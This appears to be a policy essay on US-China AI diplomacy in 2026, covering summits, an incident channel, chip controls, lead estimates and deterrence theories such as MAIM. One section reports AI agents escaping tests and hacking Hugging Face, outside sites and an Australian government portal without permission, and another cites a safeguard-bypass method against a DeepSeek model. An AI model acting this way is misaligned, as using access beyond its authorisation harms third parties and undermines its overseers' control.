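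Beijing has even chosen to give up some American compute. According to The Cipher Brief, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips by June, but the chips had not arrived because Beijing was quietly steering the companies towards Chinese suppliers. In the short run, this makes AI harder to build and use in China. It is the clearest case in the economy of China accepting slower progress because of American power, but Beijing's aim was to depend less on America so that Chinese companies could automate later without its permission.

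## Has the lead given Washington leverage in talks with Beijing?

Even if the American lead hasn't made China automate less, it may have made China easier to negotiate with. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this case from the Beijing summit on 14 May 2026, saying the United States could have "fulsome discussions" with the Chinese on AI "because we are in the lead" (CNBC, 2026). He doubted that the discussions would be the same if China were as far ahead. He repeated the argument at the Economic Club of New York on 23 June, saying the Chinese were willing to talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead". He also called China getting ahead the biggest risk of AI, greater than safety or job losses (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*).

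Bessent claimed both that China comes to talks because it is behind and that Washington will get its way in them. He told CNBC that the United States would put its own best practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world". Only the second claim describes leverage, because a government can attend talks without conceding anything.

In the same interview, Bessent also attributed American bargaining power to trade. Asked who had the upper hand, he said that a country with a trade deficit always has the stronger position, and that America was China's largest customer. So if China made a concession, it would be hard to tell whether America's lead in AI or its position in trade had produced it.

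### Beijing, May

In Beijing, the Americans wanted a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors. Anthropic's Mythos had just exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and Lawder reported that banks were making urgent repairs. The two presidents agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI.

Neither government gave the planned AI dialogue much prominence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit does not mention AI, though it covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and four named rare minerals. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026) does not mention it either, although Wang answered seven questions at length. On 19 May, Beijing confirmed the dialogue when a reporter asked about it at a routine press conference, according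 to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

### New York and Washington, September

Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, four days before Xi went to the White House. Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent said he wanted more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). The Chinese account of the meeting, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which gives no details.

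At the White House, Xi proposed that the two countries continue their AI dialogue and guard together against AI misuse. Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The two governments then published nearly identical paragraphs, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. Both governments said they would hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and open a channel for AI incidents.

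The texts differ mainly in what they call the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. The Chinese government's English text uses "AI" throughout. Adopting Trump's term would have conceded very little, but Beijing apparently didn't do so outside the meeting.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents are serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. If a Chinese company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a bank in Singapore, the published texts would not oblige Beijing to call Washington.

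Washington also set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House science chief, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A government would need some kind of international governance to use its lead to bind China to strict rules.

### Shenzhen, November

Before the third summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported his speech on 10 November. The presidents met on 19 November and agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Trump said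 they had also discussed superintelligence, without defining it.

Bessent was more specific the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. In the same sentence, he said that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second rule is looser. A drone that picks out a truck and destroys it has made a military decision, but hardly anyone would call the strike a major military action. The second rule would therefore allow thousands of drones that the first would forbid.

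*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Voice of America did not find the agreement in any written statement from either government. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", almost the same words Xi had used at a conference in Shanghai in July.

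### China's conditions

China had also made demands. Around the start of September, the state broadcaster, China Central Television, published a post that many analysts took as Beijing's terms for the coming talks. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, includes translated excerpts in its report *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

The first condition was to separate "a genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". An AI agent that breaks into hospitals would presumably be a security threat. Beijing would probably count distillation and the popularity of Chinese open-weight models as competition, and it could argue that American chip controls are too. Accepting the distinction would therefore remove several of Washington's main complaints from the agenda.

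The second condition was that any rules must bind American companies too. The post attacked Anthropic by name and asked why China should restrict its models and disclose their risks before Washington had investigated its own companies and put them through outside audits.

The Center for American Progress replied that Washington had already met much of this. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. The federal government had used export controls to take Mythos and Fable off the market for weeks, and had persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Meanwhile, it exempted Chinese open-weight models from its voluntary framework for frontier AI.

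This seems too generous, because the framework is secret and one state's audits don't begin for another year. A suspicious official in Beijing would want to read the rules before believing they applied to Anthropic.

China came to the September talks even though neither condition had been met, so the post was probably an opening position. But it shows that Beijing wants more information about American AI companies and more restraint from them. Washington can offer these things only because its companies are ahead, so the lead does give it something to trade. But Trump doesn't want to restrain American companies and Kratsios doesn't want international rules, so for now Washington is unwilling to offer what Beijing most wants.

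### Other reasons for China to talk

The two governments were discussing AI before Trump returned to office. Fudan University traces the dialogue to the San Francisco summit of November 2023, under Joe Biden. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese about American restrictions, and they issued no joint statement. In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This agreement is narrower than the Shenzhen one, but firmer because the White House put it in writing.

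American companies were also ahead in 2024, so these talks fit the claim that China negotiates because it is behind. They are weaker evidence that the lead gives Washington leverage. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University thinks China was two to three years behind at the time. If he is right, Washington had a much longer lead than it has today, but obtained only one round of talks and a sentence about nuclear weapons.

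American accidents gave China a newer reason to talk. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its internal models had also hacked outside sites. Both companies paused training, strengthened their safeguards and then largely restarted. It later emerged that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government portal without permission in June, and Chinese officials could easily imagine the same happening to one of theirs.

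The accidents can't explain why Xi agreed to a dialogue in May, because nobody outside the companies knew of them then. They may explain why Bessent's emphasis changed between May, when he talked about keeping models away from criminals and terrorists, and September, when he asked for an alert system for AI incidents. He hadn't dropped the earlier concern, since he was still raising non-state actors in late August and an incident could be an attack by criminals.

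The Communist Party's fear of disorder supports the same conclusion. The Center for American Progress argues that a rogue AI could cause nationwide chaos and so threaten the party's rule. It adds that Beijing probably thinks it can manage its own companies, and worries more about an American company that rushes out a model under pressure from investors. The think tank inferred this from the party's interests, without inside knowledge. However, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, left runaway AI out of his list of risks.

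If China is talking because it fears accidents at American AI companies, Bessent is partly right, because Beijing would worry less if those companies were years behind. But that fear gives Washington little leverage. Beijing would want the United States to reduce the danger, and wouldn't expect to make concessions in return for a meeting.

Trade and Taiwan gave Beijing reasons to meet Trump regardless of AI. In his May briefing, Wang Yi called Taiwan the most important issue between the two countries, and said that if they handled it well they could put more energy into cooperation. In September the leaders extended their trade truce by two months and kept working on tariff cuts for roughly $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two countries discussed AI alongside these subjects, and Bessent and He,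 who negotiated on AI in New York, are also their main trade negotiators.

China gives up little by agreeing to a dialogue on AI, and doing so may please an American president whose decisions on tariffs and arms sales matter much to Beijing. China also has leverage of its own. In 2025 it responded to American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. In late September 2026 the White House was still working to get shipments back to what it called appropriate levels.

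Trade and Taiwan probably explain why the presidents met three times in seven months, and the accidents help explain why the meetings produced an incident channel. Being behind may have made China more curious about what American companies were doing. Bessent, who knows the negotiations far better than any outsider, may have seen signs of this in private. He also had a reason to stress it, because he was arguing for policies to keep America ahead.

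### Did China lose interest after Kimi K3?

China's interest in talks seems to have grown as the American lead appeared to shrink, though the opposite would be expected if China talks because it is behind. In May, Wang left AI out of a long briefing. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and for some weeks many people thought that China had nearly caught up. By the end of September, Beijing had agreed to a regular dialogue and an incident channel, and the state news agency put the word "Urgent" in the headline when it announced them (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)).

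That counts against Bessent's claim, but only a little. OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape five days after Moonshot announced K3, so a new fear of accidents could have hidden any drop in China's interest in talks caused by catching up. Chinese officials may also have known that K3 was not as close to the American models as it looked. American and British testers found within a week that it was far behind in hacking, the ability that had alarmed China's security services most. And Bessent was making a comparison with a world in which China is far ahead, and K3 came nowhere near putting it there.

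K3 may have affected China's terms more than its willingness to talk. Beijing set no public conditions in May but had set two by early September. Either a stronger Chinese industry or anger at Washington could explain the change. On 22 July the White House had accused Moonshot of copying Fable, and it was reportedly considering action against Chinese open-weight models. A demand to keep technological competition out of security talks would be a natural response to such accusations, whatever the size of the American lead.

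### The case for shared interest

In a report published before the September talks, the Center for American Progress argued that the two countries need shared self-interest, not mutual trust, to discuss pacing. It is enough that both understand how bad losing control of frontier AI would be. On this view, the size of the lead hardly matters, because a government that fears losing control of AI has the same reason to cooperate whether it is six months behind or ahead.

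The think tank wanted the Americans to begin with a technical briefing on OpenAI's accident and let the Chinese ask questions. The Americans should then ask outright whether China was open to ways of slowing AI development when a genuine security threat appeared. The think tank borrowed China's own phrase here, reasoning that a narrow definition both sides accept is the first step to any agreement. The report quotes Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as saying that "a huge way to influence China" is to show honestly what Americans are observing and what they are doing about it. If Toner is right, the lead helps Washington most in these talks by giving it early experience of what can go wrong, which could persuade Beijing without pressuring it.

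The report proposed five results for September. Two of them came about in some form.

| Proposal | Result by early December |
| --- | --- |
| A "red phone" for urgent AI safety concerns | An incident channel, with no definition of an incident |
| A definition of a security threat serious enough to require pacing | None published |
| A regular working group on pacing | A regular dialogue on "risks and benefits", with no mention of pacing |
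| A joint declaration that research on controlling AI should be public | None published |
| A joint statement by the presidents on loss of control | Separate statements, with no commitment to discuss pacing |

The least obvious proposal is to publish research on controlling AI. The think tank argues that better control techniques aren't a lasting competitive advantage, because keeping them secret makes a rival more likely to build something uncontrollable. It thinks the United States might gain from publishing some of this research even if China published nothing, since Chinese companies could build it into the open-weight models that people everywhere download. This is one of the more practical ideas in the report because it doesn't depend on leverage or even on Chinese cooperation.

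Pacing is harder to agree on, because going slowly puts someone at a disadvantage. Both governments would benefit if nobody lost control of an AI system, but each would prefer the other to do most of the slowing down. A Chinese official who accepted everything in the report could reasonably conclude that American companies should wait while Chinese ones catch up, since the most dangerous systems are American. Dario Amodei's "speed limit" is nearly the opposite, since it would keep the democracies ahead.

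Shared interest is therefore enough for a hotline, which requires little of either side, but probably not for an agreement on how much each would give up in a slowdown. The two governments would have to bargain over that, and leverage would matter, but they haven't started. Bessent said on 8 September that America couldn't pause because China wouldn't, and there is no public sign that either government has formally asked the other to slow down.

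### What has China given up?

China has given up very little that outsiders can see. It has agreed to attend a dialogue, as it did in 2023. It has also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but the Chinese military's newspaper has insisted on human commanders since at least 2018. That promise has no published text, and there is no way to check whether China keeps it. China has not agreed to stop distilling American models, to limit what its companies release for download, or to slow the automation of AI research. A week before the New York talks, Zhipu announced that it was raising money for its self-training system.

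China's most expensive public commitments of 2026 were purchases, including the Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion of American farm products a year, and at least 10 million tonnes of coal in 2027 and 2028. China made these commitments in negotiations over tariffs and access to the American market, where Washington would have much the same bargaining power even if the best AI model in the world were Chinese. The two governments may also have made private promises.

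Washington hasn't offered much for Chinese restraint in AI either. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. China still went ahead with the meeting, perhaps because it badly wanted the talks or because it expected to give up nothing in them. Chips look like Washington's best bargaining tool, but Bessent himself said the Chinese had ordered few of the H200s they were allowed to buy, because they were trying to build their own.

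The incident channel is the one thing China might not have agreed to without American AI, because using it could mean admitting to an embarrassing accident. Its value depends on whether the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Beijing declined the American defence secretary's request for a call with his Chinese counterpart.

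## Would a wider lead bring restraint or provoke a response?

China conceded little in 2026, while the American lead was a matter of months. Some Americans think a longer lead would achieve more, but they disagree about how to use it. Some would use part of it for safety work, President Trump and Treasury Secretary Bessent would keep pushing ahead, and Anthropic wants democracies to use it to set the world's rules for AI.

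### Extending the lead to over two years

The Institute for Progress (IFP) thinks American policy could extend the lead from about eight months to over two years. It expects tighter chip controls to add several months and stopping distillation to add about seven. Better protection against theft would stop China from suddenly erasing the lead, but wouldn't lengthen it.

These figures don't quite add up. Eight months plus seven is fifteen, so the chip controls would have to add more than nine months to bring the total above two years, and "several" usually means fewer than that. The two gains also overlap, because a company short of chips benefits less from distillation, as IFP points out. Chip controls may therefore already bring some of the seven months.

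Another calculation does give two years. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year and nothing but compute matters, a country at a disadvantage of *R* to one is behind by

$$12 \log_{10} R \text{ months}$$

IFP thinks tighter controls could put China at a hundredfold disadvantage, which would leave it 24 months behind. But the formula behind that estimate overstates today's lead, perhaps because of distillation, and Washington would have to stop nearly all distillation, smuggling and foreign chip rental for a two-year lead. The lead would be shorter if efficiency is improving faster than tenfold a year. About a year and a half seems a fairer reading of IFP's numbers. Even that lead would take time to build, because the chips China already has will keep working for years.

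A longer lead improves safety only if American companies use it to slow down, or to move people and chips from building stronger models to controlling them. If they advance at a fraction *s* of their usual speed while China keeps its pace, a lead of *L* months lasts *L*/(1 − *s*) months before China catches up.

| Speed of American companies | How long an 8-month lead lasts | How long a 24-month lead lasts |
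| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete pause | 8 months | 24 months |
| Half speed | 16 months | 48 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 32 months | 96 months |

If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would probably slow down too, because they would have less to copy. But no government would want to use up its whole lead.

IFP wants the government to decide in advance which kinds of automated research would be too dangerous, and to set thresholds for them. One of its examples is an AI system that finds a practical attack on a widely used encryption method. If a company crossed a threshold, it would have an incentive to move compute from the risky research to safety work or new uses for existing models. IFP doesn't propose a general slowdown, and AI might still improve faster than it does today.

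This is the best argument for a longer lead, because it explains what America would get for the months it gave up. Its main weakness is that a national lead doesn't belong to any one company. If America is two years ahead of China but OpenAI is two weeks behind Anthropic, Anthropic can't pause for a month without losing first place. To pause, the companies would need an agreement among themselves or a rule from Washington, and either would also be useful with a lead of eight months.

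IFP also says that a longer lead would give Washington more leverage, but says less about how. Perhaps a country far ahead could offer to slow down without falling behind, and a rival that fears American accidents might give something in return. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, has suggested agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American AI, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

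Such a bargain would require each side to check on the other. Inspectors could measure a data centre's power use, which follows different patterns when training a model and when serving customers. They could also rerun a small sample of the data centre's work to check it. None of this technology is mature, and IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide are working on it. Developing it would be a good use of a few extra months of lead.

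Some advocates of pressure doubt that China wants a bargain over safety. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* says that Washington sent technical experts to the 2024 talks, while Beijing sent diplomats to complain about chip controls. CFR infers that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to close the gap. If so, Washington's most useful offer would be chips, but trading them would shrink the lead that was supposed to give it leverage.

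### The argument against ever pausing

Trump and Bessent don't want to give up any of America's lead in AI. In May Trump postponed an executive order on AI because he feared it would undermine America's position, as Dang and Quaggin reported in *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep ‘lead’ over China*. He later signed one that sets up a framework for companies to work with the government on the risks of their models. In November he told CBS that he didn't mind guardrails but would not accept rules that left America in "a deep second position", according to The Yeshiva World's *NO ILLUSIONS*.

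Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted by the Center for American Progress). If America stopped alone, the world would still get the dangerous AI a few months later, from a country that might be less careful with it, and America would be less able to defend itself. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports him saying that Chinese models can be 80 or 90 percent as powerful as American ones but come without guardrails.

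He is probably right about what China would do. Chinese companies are automating as much AI research as their chips allow, and there is little reason to think they would stop if Anthropic did. But this is only an argument against pausing alone, and most serious proposals call for both countries to slow down. A Chinese official could also say that China can't pause because the Americans won't, and both men would be right until one country offered to slow down together. Trump said in late September that he didn't want an AI safety deal with China.

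Bessent's position is also not entirely consistent. That month the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower work on the most advanced models. When an interviewer asked Bessent about executives who wanted regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down." A voluntary slowdown would shrink America's lead as much as a compulsory one.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, raises a different objection to speed, arguing that countries give up safety rules for an advantage that vanishes within months. He cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. That is weak evidence, because percentages are a misleading measure of the gap. Measured by how many months Chinese models trail American ones, the gap has lasted for years.

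Abiri's argument works better for dangers than for advantages. America doesn't want anyone to have a model that can help make a biological weapon. If an American company rushes one out, a Chinese company may offer the same ability for free within a year, ending America's brief lead.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic published *2028* on 14 May 2026, the day American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Beijing. It describes two possible futures. In the first, Washington closes the loopholes in its chip controls and disrupts distillation, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and pulling further away. In the second, Washington does too little. Chinese models are a few months behind, and China makes up for the gap by adopting them faster and selling them cheaply abroad.

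Anthropic argues that a close race is bad for safety, because companies skip tests and governments hesitate to regulate. It adds that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. In tests by CAISI, the American government's testing body, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic also expects safety talks with China to go best when America is far ahead.

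The case for a lasting American compute advantage is fairly strong. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. As AI does more of the research, more compute should also bring more new ideas, so an advantage in chips could lead to an advantage in methods.

Anthropic has a large commercial interest in the policies it recommends. It asks Washington to deny chips to its Chinese competitors, stop them from copying its models and promote American AI abroad, and each of these would help it sell more. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and Anthropic also favours safety rules that would cost it money. But it is a reason to be more sceptical where the company asserts something without much evidence. For example, it says that a government could put new military abilities into the field "in weeks, not years", which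 is plausible for hacking but not for most weapons.

The first scenario also includes little detail about how China reacts. Anthropic writes that an "overwhelming AI advantage is a powerful deterrent to aggression" and that it would give Washington leverage over AI governance and trade. China responds by spending more on chips, fails to catch up and becomes more cooperative. But the Chinese government has just learned that it will fall further behind every year in a technology that Anthropic expects to alter the balance of power among nations. It might well cooperate, but it might also try to stop America while it still could.

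### Deterrence or spiral?

Long before AI, people disagreed about how a rival would react to strength. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis described two models that lead to opposite advice.

In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand and is looking for weakness. If it sees a state hesitate or make concessions, it concludes that it can safely demand more. The state therefore prevents war by being strong and making that obvious. Supporters of this model often point to the 1930s, when Britain and France made concessions to Hitler and still ended up at war.

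In the spiral model, both sides mainly want to be safe. Each arms because it fears the other, and assumes the other can see that its own intentions are peaceful. When the other side arms in response, the first sees this as proof of aggression and arms further. The way to prevent war is then to reassure the rival. The usual example is Europe before 1914, though historians disagree about how well it fits.

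A policy that suits one of Jervis's models makes things worse in the other, because firmness frightens a rival that is already afraid and concessions encourage a greedy one. Jervis did not think either model was always right, so a government has to judge what its rival wants, often without being sure.

Jervis added in a 1978 article that the security dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when other states can't tell which one a state is preparing for. The second condition applies to AI. Mythos finds software flaws whether its users want to repair or exploit them, so an American official could sincerely call the model defensive and a Chinese official could sincerely disagree.

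China's reaction to Mythos fits the spiral model better, since people there called for a Chinese equivalent. But CFR's account of the 2024 talks fits the deterrence model, because it describes a government that uses dialogue to gain an advantage. Both models could apply. China's security services may fear American hacking while its diplomats try to get more chips.

Each side also seems to read the other's willingness to talk as weakness. Bessent says the Chinese talk because they are behind. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said before the September summit that Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was getting ahead. If each government believes this about the other, it will expect the other to concede.

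### Why a rival might act early

A country that expects to be much weaker in five years may prefer a confrontation now. Goldstein and Salib (2025) warn in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that either country could start a war merely because it expects the other to leap ahead in AI.

Goldstein and Salib compare the AI race to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish should run, but if both runners begin at the starting line, they should agree to cancel. Goldstein and Salib therefore argue that America and China should cooperate more as the gap narrows, since each is then more likely to lose. But a wide lead also gives the follower a reason to cheat, because a runner ten miles from the finish has no hope of winning and nothing to lose by tripping the leader.

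Japan in 1941 shows that this can happen. America cut off Japan's oil that summer, and Japanese planners calculated that their stocks would run down within about two years. Japan attacked in December, although many of its leaders doubted that they could win a long war. The comparison with chip controls is limited, because Japan was already fighting in China and its navy could not move without oil, whereas China can run its economy and armed forces on older chips.

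Nuclear weapons also make an early war much less attractive. America considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but decided against it, even though China did not yet have a bomb. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a preventive war. China has many safer ways to respond, such as stealing a model or blocking rare earth exports. These are more likely than a war, but a government that felt desperate could start with them and then escalate.

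### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang based *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) on this danger. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They expect that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence. China would sabotage an American project if it saw one getting close, and America would do the same to a Chinese project.

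The saboteurs could begin by spying and secretly spoiling training runs. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power supply or cooling, and as a last resort they could bomb it. Data centres are large, expensive and hard to hide. Since each government knows the other could wreck its project, neither has much to gain from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

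In this theory, the threat of sabotage deters the leader. China can make America hold back if its hackers or missiles are good enough, even if its models are worse. A wider American lead would not make China show restraint and might lead it to sabotage sooner.

MAIM is less stable than nuclear deterrence because it requires a state to know when its rival is about to succeed and to act before then. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, which is easy to detect. Analysts at the RAND Corporation and elsewhere have doubted that MAIM would work, and the main objections concern red lines, secrecy and escalation.

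Companies automate AI research gradually, so there is no obvious red line. China might tolerate a thousand research agents at Anthropic and regard a million as a bid for dominance, but Anthropic wouldn't know where China's limit was between the two. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to spell out what they would respond to. A vague threat can still deter, as vague nuclear threats sometimes did, but a rival can more easily cross the line by accident.

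Progress can also be hard to detect. Satellite photos of a data centre don't show whether the researchers inside have found a much better method. By the time China learned of a breakthrough, copies of the model might be running in several places. Sabotage might then delay America by only a few weeks, too little to justify the risk.

The risk is escalation. If the power failed at an American data centre during a crisis over Taiwan, Washington might take it for the start of a war. It could also blame China for an ordinary fault or for something one of America's own AI agents had done. The plan suggests building data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, but Washington would still regard a missile strike in Nevada as an act of war.

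Protecting American AI against theft and sabotage makes the problem harder. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and specialists what would do most to protect AI, and the group put a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage first. Such a strategy makes sense for America, but if China is reassured by its ability to sabotage American data centres, securing them would remove that reassurance, and China might want to act before the defences were in place.

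MAIM is therefore more convincing as a description of what a frightened government might do than as a way to keep the peace. It gives Washington a reason not to appear close to winning outright.

### Could a lead ever be decisive?

All these fears assume that a lead in AI could become overwhelming. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough technological superiority for complete world domination. Bessent made a similar point in September, when he said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

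The writer Dan Wang is sceptical. In a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, he writes that China is behind, but not by years, so its companies could probably achieve superintelligence soon after an American company did. Unless the advantage were decisive immediately, America might lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb.

Nuclear weapons are another reason to doubt that a wider lead would give America a decisive advantage. To dominate China safely, America would have to destroy or intercept almost all of China's more than 600 warheads. If 100 survived a first strike and a missile shield stopped 95 percent of them, five would still reach American cities. Better AI might help to find mobile launchers and submarines, but America would have to find nearly all of them, and its missile defences would have to work the first time. Patell and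 Guest doubt a decisive advantage for the same reason, and cite several researchers who reached similar conclusions.

However, a country might do great harm without dominating the world. An army with much better AI could win a war over Taiwan that stayed conventional, or shut down a rival's banks. China might also act on the fear of a decisive American advantage, even if that fear were mistaken.

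If the sceptics are right, a two-year lead is less dangerous and less valuable. The people who promise the most from a lead have therefore given China the best reasons to fear it. Bessent says that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, and a Chinese official can draw the same conclusion about America pulling away.

### How America could reassure China

Patell and Guest asked how America could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call this restraint, and it doesn't require America to give up its lead.

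An American promise not to dominate China is not enough. It would bind an aggressive American government only if America would lose at least as much by breaking it, in reputation or anything else, as it would gain by dominating China. If AI made domination possible, that gain could be enormous, and a country no longer subject to anyone else's power would hardly care about its reputation.

Spending money just to show goodwill works no better. An aggressive government would spend the money too, since it would gain even more from being left alone until it is ready. Even a Chinese leader who trusted one American president would have to worry about the next, and about how overwhelming power might change either of them.

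Patell and Guest therefore look for measures that would make aggression harder or more expensive.

| Measure | What America would give up | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public promises and regular diplomacy | Very little | America could easily break its word |
| Rules that make AI models respect other countries' sovereignty | Some military uses | Users can get round the rules and developers can change them |
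| More power for Congress over first strikes and covert action | Speed and secrecy | An AI attack might be over before the law applied |
| Large numbers of AI chips in a third country, which could seize them | Control over part of its compute | America might take them back by force |
| Weapons that work only after an enemy attacks | The ability to strike first with them | Either side might fool the sensors, or America might keep other weapons |
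| Automatic shutdown of important systems if America strikes first | Protection against false alarms | America might build new systems without the switch |

The first three are possible now, but they would probably persuade China only in combination. An earlier bill on war powers shows why the details matter. It defined a significant conflict as a combat operation expected to last more than a week, which would exclude an attack that AI completed in an afternoon. Washington has also been moving in the opposite direction on rules for AI models, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons showed.

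The last three would be much stronger evidence of restraint, but Patell and Guest consider it very unlikely that America would agree to them today. A simpler limit may be more realistic. For example, a missile that switches itself off if it enters a certain country's airspace is easier to build than one that can determine who started a war.

Reassurance doesn't have to be complete, because China is uncertain about several things at once. In the paper's model, the weaker country loses *c* if it attacks early and a larger amount, *V<sub>B</sub>*, if it waits and the other side dominates it, so it attacks early only if it thinks the chance of domination is greater than *c*/*V<sub>B</sub>*. If domination would be ten times as bad as an early war, that threshold is ten percent.

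Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60 percent chance that America would get it first and a 40 percent chance that America would then use it against them. Multiplying these gives a 12 percent chance of domination, which is above the limit. If American measures halve the chance that America would use its advantage, the result falls to 6 percent and China waits. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how imperfect promises could still prevent a war. A much wider lead would raise the chance that America gets the advantage first, which could cancel the benefit of those measures.

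### When a lead and reassurance can work together

A lead could help bring restraint if Washington asked for something specific and accepted the same limit itself. China has no reason to agree to a demand that it not challenge American leadership. A rule that people must approve any AI-designed successor above a certain level of ability would at least apply to both countries, and IFP's thresholds are a start on defining that level.

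Washington would also have to be willing to give up some of its lead. If American companies slowed down when China did, a Chinese official could tell his superiors that restraint had achieved something. A president could approve a three-month slowdown more easily with an 18-month lead than with an eight-month one, but a longer lead doesn't help in this way if the president will never slow down.

For a wider lead to bring restraint, China would need to believe that being behind was tolerable. It could accept having the second-best models for some years if it kept a secure nuclear deterrent, ordinary trade and a reasonable prospect of catching up. Bessent offered some of this reassurance in November, when The Straits Times reported him saying that America wanted "to de-risk, not to decouple" from China. Six days later Washington tightened its chip rules again. Controls aimed at the most dangerous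 uses would be easier to combine with reassurance than a policy of keeping China behind for good.

Finally, each side would have to be able to check what the other was doing. Without inspection, China couldn't tell an American slowdown from a secret project, and America couldn't tell whether China was using the time to overtake it. The data centres would have to be secure against theft but open enough to satisfy inspectors.

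Trust matters less than any of this. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition, a position close to Bessent's. The two countries could start by writing the Shenzhen understanding on human control of military decisions into a joint text and defining which incidents they must report. Neither step would reduce America's lead.

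A moderate lead is probably best. With a lead of eight months, Washington is afraid to slow down at all. If the lead were several years and growing, China might conclude that it would never catch up, and American promises would mean little to it. A lead of about a year that China expected to narrow would give both governments more room for restraint, but Washington can't control the gap that precisely.
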